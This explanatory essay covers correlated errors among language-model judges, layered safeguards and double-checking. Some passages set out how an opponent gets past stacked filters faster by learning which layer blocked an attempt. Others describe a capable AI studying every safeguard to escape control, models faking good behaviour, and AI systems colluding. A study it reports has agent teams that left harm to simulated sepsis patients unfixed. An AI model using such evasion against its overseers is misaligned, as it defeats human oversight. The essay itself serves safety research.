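Language models now check much of the work of other language models, because these models write faster than people can review. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Even a judge chosen from a different company to avoid shared mistakes may make the same ones, because companies train their models in similar ways on overlapping collections of text. Millikan's measurements shared an error in a similar way, because they all relied on one wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

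### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

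On the first leaderboard, the rate was only about 2 percentage points higher if both models had the same maker. It was about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, regardless of who made them. On the second leaderboard, accuracy mattered less than a shared maker or architecture. Higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared maker about 7, and a shared architecture about 8.

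But random choice is a low standard, because test writers include wrong answers that look right, and people with quite different educations fall for them too. An error in the answer key would also make good models agree on an answer marked wrong. The measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for tempting answers by using all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match, and it counts only the agreement beyond that.

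The link with accuracy resembles van der Meulen's finding that programs' failures became more correlated as the programs became more reliable. Better models can still be wrong together less often, even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong and their errors have a phi correlation of 0.3. Both are then wrong on 15.3% of questions. Two better models that each get 5% wrong, with a correlation of 0.6, are both wrong on only 3.1%. But in the weaker pair, each model is right on 49% of the questions the other gets wrong, compared with 38% in the better pair. As models improve in this way, there are fewer mistakes to catch, and a second model catches a smaller share of them.

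### Judges that accept their own kind of mistake

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at how this affects judging. They needed a measure of similarity that did not rise just because both models were good. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An existing measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

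error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues modified this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice. A model that is 51% sure of an answer is very similar to one that is 49% sure of it, even if their final choices differ.

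Nine AI judges then marked written answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because an accurate model tends to resemble an accurate judge. But the correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%.

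Kim and colleagues' data suggest how this happens. If a judge uses its own answers as the key, it will pass wrong answers that match its own and reject right answers that don't. When they simulated this kind of judging, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. Barring models from marking their own work therefore doesn't remove the problem, because a judge will also pass mistakes it shares with a similar model.

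### What a panel of judges adds

Developers often have several judges vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families (lines of related models from one company), including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

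The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and five would have carried nearly as much, about 2.0. Kohli repeated the test on another set of sentences and on a task of choosing the more plausible of two explanations.

| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of its best judge |
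|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The last column relies on hindsight, since Kohli identified the best judge from the same items. Someone choosing a judge in advance might choose a worse one. Still, the panel never did clearly better than its best member. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes hardly helped, even when they used the correct labels.

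All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items in the first set, and that label was correct 91% of the time. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous label would almost never have been wrong.

Some of these errors are debatable. Kohli took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. If 55 people out of 100 say that one sentence leaves the truth of another open and 45 say that the two contradict each other, a model that chooses "contradiction" isn't clearly mistaken. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the errors were wrong choices of "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. The models may share a looser idea of contradiction than most of the annotators had. The judges would then be wrong less often than the figures suggest, but their votes would still be just as redundant. Kohli also found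 about two effective votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies on RewardBench, and 0.40 between different Gemini models. On that test, pairing judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated than pairing two Gemini models. The leading judges were more accurate than a group of open models, but their errors were much more correlated with each other.

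Average correlations can also hide how often all the models in a group fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 15 leading models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in the other. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted about one such question in each set. The gap remained when the group had only one model from each company. The counts are small enough that a few errors in the answer keys would matter, but no method of choosing among the 15 models' answers could have answered those questions correctly.

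The correlation appears to be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from different questions, and the correlation depends partly on how surprising the events are. If three well-informed forecasters each give an unlikely event a 10% chance and it happens, all three will have the same large error without having made a mistake.

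Agreement among repeated answers from one model is no safer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from 53 graduate students who had asked OpenAI models the same questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. A limited check with Claude models found some of the same consistent errors. These models are all old, and newer ones may behave differently.

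### Bringing in a model from another family

These correlations leave room for a judge from another family to help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied systems in which one model, the solver, keeps trying a problem until a judge accepts an answer. They measured the judge's value by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all the solver's answers that are right

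Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers. If the judge also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other model families. A model accepted more wrong answers the more its own written solutions resembled those it was checking. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families.

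Some of the advantage of checking across families may come from pairing a strong judge with a weak solver. A strong model checking its own work can find only mistakes that a strong model failed to avoid, while other families' work also includes easy mistakes by weaker models. A less accurate solver also has more room to improve.

The gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on factual questions. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku much faster than they could solve it. Checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it, so two models that both failed to learn a fact can't correct each other on it.

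Song's experiment compares a second review by the same model with one by another company's model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. In a new session, without the original conversation, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Claude review raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while a review by GPT-5.4 raised it to 85 (56.7%). GPT-5.4 therefore caught 29 of the 94 errors the first review missed, and the second Claude review caught 8.

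The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a better one. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, while the second Claude review found at most 37. In the cases with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and one review by each model found 82, a gap that chance could easily explain. Claude and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss some of the same errors. Together they found 85, but two reviewers with the same individual scores and independent misses would have found about 96.

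A cheaper outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no advantage over Claude. Song scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct, and Flash scored 24.0% to Claude's 28.6%. But these scores measure each reviewer working alone, so they are little help in predicting which of Claude's misses Flash would catch. Flash's finds overlapped with Claude's by 37%, while two Claude reviews overlapped by 52%. Flash may therefore have been a better partner for Claude than its score suggests, although some of the lower overlap comes from Flash finding fewer errors.

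The type of work mattered too. Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code, 40.7% to 37.2%, but much lower on tutorials, 24.5% to 42.1%.

Song later audited the records and found serious weaknesses. In one set of reviews from Claude's original session, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced these findings and excluded the set. The other records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output to check.

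The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program compared each finding with a Korean description of the error, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found. The main comparison also used one of the best combinations of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs still found more of the errors (45–57%) than pairs of Claude reviews (30–43%), but those results may have the same scoring bias.

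### Asking one model different questions

The second check can also use the same model with a different prompt. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent searched for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model, find the errors in 140 flawed proofs, and ended up with 12. The model found the right error in 137 of the proofs with at least one of these prompts, but in only 108 with the strictest prompt alone.

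The agent had developed the prompts on the same proofs, so 137 overstates how well they would do on new ones. But the prompts show how different questions can expose different mistakes. The model often filled a gap in a proof itself and then accepted the proof. One prompt uses this habit by asking the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs any real repair.

A single prompt could wrongly reject up to 37% of correct proofs, so rejecting a proof whenever any one prompt leads to a rejection would throw out many correct ones. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second system that calls the model 12 times, five times with the same general prompt and seven times with specialised prompts. It accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls approve it.

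Asking separate questions worked better than running the best single prompt 12 times, even though Naik and colleagues chose the voting threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing the results. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt helped little. The model, its training and the proofs were the same throughout, so the advantage came from separating the questions. This didn't make up for every weakness of a small model. On one set of proofs, GPT-OSS-120B with this system missed 14% of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.2 missed 5%.

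Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites a solution as a series of lists before the model checks it. Each list states what the argument has established so far. Every step from one list to the next must have a justification, which can be a known result, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. Separate judges then check whether each justification covers everything that changed. If an argument relies on an unstated assumption that a number isn't zero, the assumption should appear as a change without a justification.

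Saldivar and Slivinski tested this on 95 proofs with one planted error each. GPT-5.5 checked each proof, either step by step or all at once.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by reading the whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
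| **Total** | **95** | **90** | **79** |

Saldivar and Slivinski had argued that the new format would help with hidden premises and invented citations but not with arithmetic or misapplied theorems, and the results were consistent with this. The same model did both kinds of checking, so neither a better model nor a different maker can explain the gap.

The evidence is less clear on a solver's own mistakes. The solver answered 185 expert-level questions and got 30 wrong. Theoria passed 105 of the answers, and Saldivar and Slivinski compared these with the 105 rated highest by each of two whole-answer judges, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. Each of the three sets was 91% to 93% correct.

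Theoria and Opus each let through 8 of the 30 wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 let through 7. Theoria and Opus both missed 2 of the 14 wrong answers that at least one of them missed (a Jaccard overlap of 0.14). Theoria and GPT-5.5 both missed 4 of the 11 that at least one of them missed (0.36).

The three methods made only 15 distinct errors between them, too few to show whether changing the method or the company made more difference. Saldivar and Slivinski take the low overlaps as a sign that step-by-step checking exposes different errors, but the two whole-answer judges, which came from different companies, also shared 4 of 11 errors. If the methods had let wrong answers through independently, each pair would have shared about two.

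Answers that passed both Theoria and Opus were right 96% of the time (74 of 77). Saldivar and Slivinski don't report how often answers that passed both whole-answer judges were right, so the improvement may come from having any second opinion.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The strongest evidence for using a different kind of check comes from Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One part is a text classifier, a language model trained to read a conversation and score how harmful it is. The other is a probe, which reads the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing a reply, and adds them up with learned weights to give its own score. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation.

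In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information. The probe let about 1.4% of the attempts succeed, fewer than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the larger one, though it also flagged more harmless science questions.

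Combining the probe with the larger text classifier gave the best result, much better than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's were, although all three had learned from similar data. This fits the rule for combining scores, under which a second score helps more when it is more accurate and less correlated with the first.

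Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it, which makes the combinations look better than they are, but equal weights for the probe and the larger text classifier did almost as well. More importantly, the probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the larger text classifier was a version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe may have helped partly because it drew on a larger model's processing of the conversation, as well as because it supplied a different kind of evidence.

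In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores decides whether to refuse. The system uses about an eighth as much compute as an earlier one with two text classifiers. People trying to defeat it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier system. These counts are too small to show that the new system is safer, but it uses much less compute with no obvious loss of safety.

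### A new design with the same errors

A judge built differently doesn't necessarily make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Ordinary judges reason before they answer, so one might expect their errors to differ from Jev's.

Rao and Callison-Burch had Jev and three ordinary judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, make about 5,000 judgements, such as rating the grammar of an essay. Using human ratings, they picked out 84 errors about which Jev had been especially confident. The ordinary judges repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated it 95% of the time. For the Decider, a similar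 model from Perplexity, the figure was 86.5%, compared with 48% for independent errors.

Jev is still useful because it is cheap. It can decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to an ordinary judge, which cut costs by more than half on most of the tests without losing accuracy. But this could add little accuracy, because the ordinary judges were seldom wrong on the cases Jev confidently got right. With ordinary judges in the same price range as the three above, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence cutoff after seeing the results.

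As in Kohli's study, some of the shared errors are open to dispute. On the tests where several people rated each item, they disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Shared training may also have contributed to the shared errors. The Decider's training code uses labels from a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna, and Jev's maker has not disclosed Jev's training data.

Jev gives its answer in a different form, but it reads the same text as the ordinary judges and applies the same criteria. The probe uses evidence that a text classifier never receives, and Theoria makes hidden premises visible before a judge looks for them. These results suggest that changing the method helps when it gives the checker something new to examine, and that changing only how the checker reports its verdict is not enough.

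A judge from another company also reads the same text. There is reasonable evidence that it can still help, but in Song's and Lu's studies some of the benefit probably came from using a better judge, and on RewardBench changing the company did not reduce the correlation. Changing what the judge examines may therefore help more than changing which company made it, but no experiment here compares the two directly. Anthropic tested its probe only alongside text classifiers built from its own models, so its results can't show whether adding the probe would also help more than adding a good text classifier from another company.

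## When does a different safeguard fail to help?

Two safeguards that seldom miss the same faults in a test may still give less protection together than the test suggested. An opponent may look for inputs that get past both, or both may depend on an assumption that turns out to be false. People may also check less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

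A crack in a wing doesn't form where inspectors are least likely to look, but a smuggler hides goods there.

Suppose a company screens messages with two filters, and each misses 10% of 1,000 possible harmful messages. If their misses are independent, 10 of the messages get past both. A message picked at random from the 1,000 then has a 1% chance of getting through, but a sender who keeps trying new ones will find one that works after an average of about 91 attempts, and can then use it every time. A third independent filter with the same miss rate would leave only one such message, which would take an average of about 500 attempts to find. Unless something stops the sender, the extra filter only makes the search longer.

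The search is much shorter if the sender can tell which filter blocked a message. Suppose one in ten wordings gets past the first filter, one in ten layouts gets past the second, and neither choice affects the other filter. A sender who learns only that the message failed needs 100 attempts on average to find a working combination, while one who knows which filter blocked it can find the wording first and then the layout, in about 19 attempts. With five such filters, the average is 100,000 attempts without that information and about 46 with it.

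Blocked attempts can also expose the sender. If each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of getting the sender permanently banned, the sender eventually succeeds 53% of the time against one filter and 9% of the time against two. Without bans, a sender who keeps trying always gets through.

An opponent also changes which faults are common, which can change the joint miss rate. The earlier two testers with opposite weaknesses together miss 5% of the faults in each half, so an opponent gains nothing by favoring one half. If either tester were run twice instead, the opponent would choose faults from its harder half and raise the joint miss rate from 13% to 25%. Using different testers can therefore protect against an opponent too, unless the opponent can create a new kind of fault that is hard for both.

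A small, deliberate change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and by 2017 many proposed defences had failed to prevent this. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defences could make a strong one. They studied two combinations whose components were designed to work together and one made from three independent defences. An attacker who adapted to the defences could defeat all three combinations with only small changes to the images.

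*ATHENA* (2020) describes a later, larger combination. The system trains many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combines their predictions, for example by a vote. Its designers had found it hard to pick two or three alterations that worked against every kind of attack, so they used many different ones. An attacker then has more to defeat at once, but He and colleagues' result means that only an attack designed against the whole collection can test its strength.

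A different safeguard may not be helping if deliberate attacks get past every layer much more often than ordinary faults do, or if an attacker succeeds more often with practice. The best way to find out is to have skilled people who know how the system works attack all of it, as people did with Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text classifier. Designers can limit the number of attempts, hide which layer blocked an input, and act on blocked attempts.

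### When the layers share an assumption

Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for using several safeguards, each of which can prevent harm if others fail. AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they follow this principle. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether methods for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

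As with the emergency generators, even a small shared weakness limits how much extra layers can help. If 2 percentage points of each technique's 10% failure rate come from an assumption that all the techniques share, and their other failures are independent, two techniques fail together about 2.7% of the time and ten still fail together 2.0% of the time.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
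- **AI feedback:** another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and change them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.
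- **Amplification:** a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the combined result.

They used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. In the table, "yes" means that it might.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
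|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept high costs or weaker performance | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to others | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
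| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The three easiest techniques to adopt, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five weaknesses, so using all three would still leave those five uncovered. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone is very risky. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend research on whether the two can work together. They also argue that researchers should often favour a technique that fails under different conditions over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest.

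The table shows few weaknesses for Scientist AI and amplification, but developers may refuse to pay for them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might pay instead. Some of the techniques may also be hard to combine because they require different ways of building a model.

The table's answers are judgements, and some are doubtful. Dung and Mai say that amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that Scientist AI may fail at very high levels of ability, but the table does not count these as weaknesses. A "yes" doesn't show how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail under it. Two techniques with the same answers could still fail at different times.

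Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety testing, which can limit the harm from a badly trained model. They consider both promising additions because these work so differently from the safeguards in the table. A company that uses them may therefore have less overlap between its safeguards than the table suggests.

Designers can look for a shared assumption by asking what has to be true for each layer to work. If two layers depend on the same condition, the next layer should depend on a different one, even if that layer is weaker. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping other methods in reserve in case conditions change.

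### Whether layers can hold against a capable AI

Critics of layered AI safety argue that even an accurate table of shared weaknesses would mislead. Calculations for nuclear plants mostly concern accidents, but a highly capable AI that wanted to escape control could study every safeguard and act only once it found a way past all of them. Failures that were uncorrelated in testing would then happen together. More layers also make a system harder to understand and create more interactions to exploit. Some critics therefore prefer one very strong safeguard, or a simple argument for safety that people can check step by step.

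Defenders reply that people often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Data centres, for instance, keep several copies of a file because disks fail. No single safeguard is yet strong enough to rely on alone, so the choice is between one imperfect layer and several. Adding a layer lowers the risk as long as its failures aren't perfectly correlated with those of the other layers and it doesn't weaken them. Even a layer that fails to stop an AI may delay it or raise an alarm.

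The critics answer that data storage is reliable because engineers have a precise theory of the errors they need to correct. There is no comparable theory of how an AI might behave, so a plan that deals with every known problem may still fail because of an unknown one.

Critics who conclude that extra layers add almost nothing must assume that the AI can find a way past all of them without a failed attempt giving it away, as in the filter example without bans. Critics who want developers to build a much stronger single layer instead must also assume that such a layer is achievable. Defenders must assume that the AI will sometimes try and fail where people can see it, that somebody will act on the warning, and that no single trick defeats every layer. If an AI could practise on copies of the safeguards, nobody would see its failed attempts. The critics' case therefore becomes stronger as AI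 systems become more capable.

### More guards and less effort

A new safeguard can also change how hard people work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's three reasons why adding guards may reduce security. Each new guard is another person who might help the attackers. Guards who expect their colleagues to act may do less themselves, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel safer may also take on more dangerous work.

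Sagan gives a real case of the danger from insiders in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded discussion at Stanford University. After death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, officials added guards. One of the new guards conspired with a guard Gandhi already trusted, and the two shot her while on duty together.

Whether social shirking cancels the benefit of extra guards depends heavily on how much effort each guard loses. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's example, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards' failures are otherwise independent.

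| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Multiplied by 0.85 | Multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

By Sagan's figures, two guards are best and six are useless. If each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, adding guards keeps helping. Bunn thinks a multiplicative model is more plausible, because many sites employ many guards and their experienced managers evidently don't think this makes the guards useless. More guards could even increase each guard's effort. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had a chance of winning.

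Neither Sagan nor Bunn had data on how guards' effort changes. In the 2017 discussion, Sagan said their exchange had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article, which Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's, had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy.

Bunn proposes using mock attacks to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform. But guards know when an attack is a mock one and may stop shirking during it, so managers also need to observe ordinary shifts. If each person's record gets worse after others join, shirking is a likely cause, and making each person responsible for a particular task may reduce it. If dangerous work expands soon after a new safeguard is added, that is a sign that managers are taking on more risk. Setting limits on that work in advance can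 prevent this.

### Double-checks that are not independent

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a child's medicine before giving it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied this practice in a children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

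The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked only 36 of these (1.0%) independently. For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse gave the other information that might influence the result. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none. The hospital's records could therefore have shown that nurses nearly always followed the rule, even though their checks were hardly ever independent.

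Where the hospital required double-checks, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses where the hospital did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, but the nurses who volunteered may also have been more careful in general. The confidence intervals for required and voluntary checks overlap, so the study doesn't show that voluntary checks work better. It also can't show how well independent checks work, because only 36 of the required checks were independent.

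*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it reviewed either did not define independent checking or did not measure how often nurses did it.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but missed the mistake.

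A second nurse who almost never disagrees, or who confirms a difficult calculation within seconds, may only be repeating the first nurse's answer. The direct remedy is blind checking, in which the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription before seeing the first nurse's figure. Hospitals may also need to require fewer double-checks and leave time for those they keep. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, common obstacles include interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

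### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also leave problems for each other to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The agents had to detect at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of these at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

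With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, recommending news articles while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

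In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it was harming patients, and fix the problem once they noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Statistically, these differences explained 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. But the evidence for this cause is weaker than that percentage would lead a reader to think, because it comes from an AI model that already knew each program's results when it read the agents' records. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

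Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't either. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable remedy was to appoint a safety lead and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

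| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Gain in cases caught over an ordinary team, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | 15 |
| Single agent | 24 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 |

The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts of the work. Even with the combination, a team using Claude Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind the single agent in the news task.

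Some of the safety gain raised the cost per patient, because safety and low cost conflicted. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and never mixed models within a team, so their results can't show whether a reviewer model from another company would have taken more responsibility.

Records of the work can reveal diffusion of responsibility, since they may show that nobody ran the complete system or that somebody noticed a problem and left it for others. A team can reduce the risk by giving one member both the duty and the authority to fix the whole system, and by testing it on realistic cases after everyone has finished. Such a test can also expose faults like the Space Shuttle's timing fault, which caused trouble only when the main and backup programs ran together.
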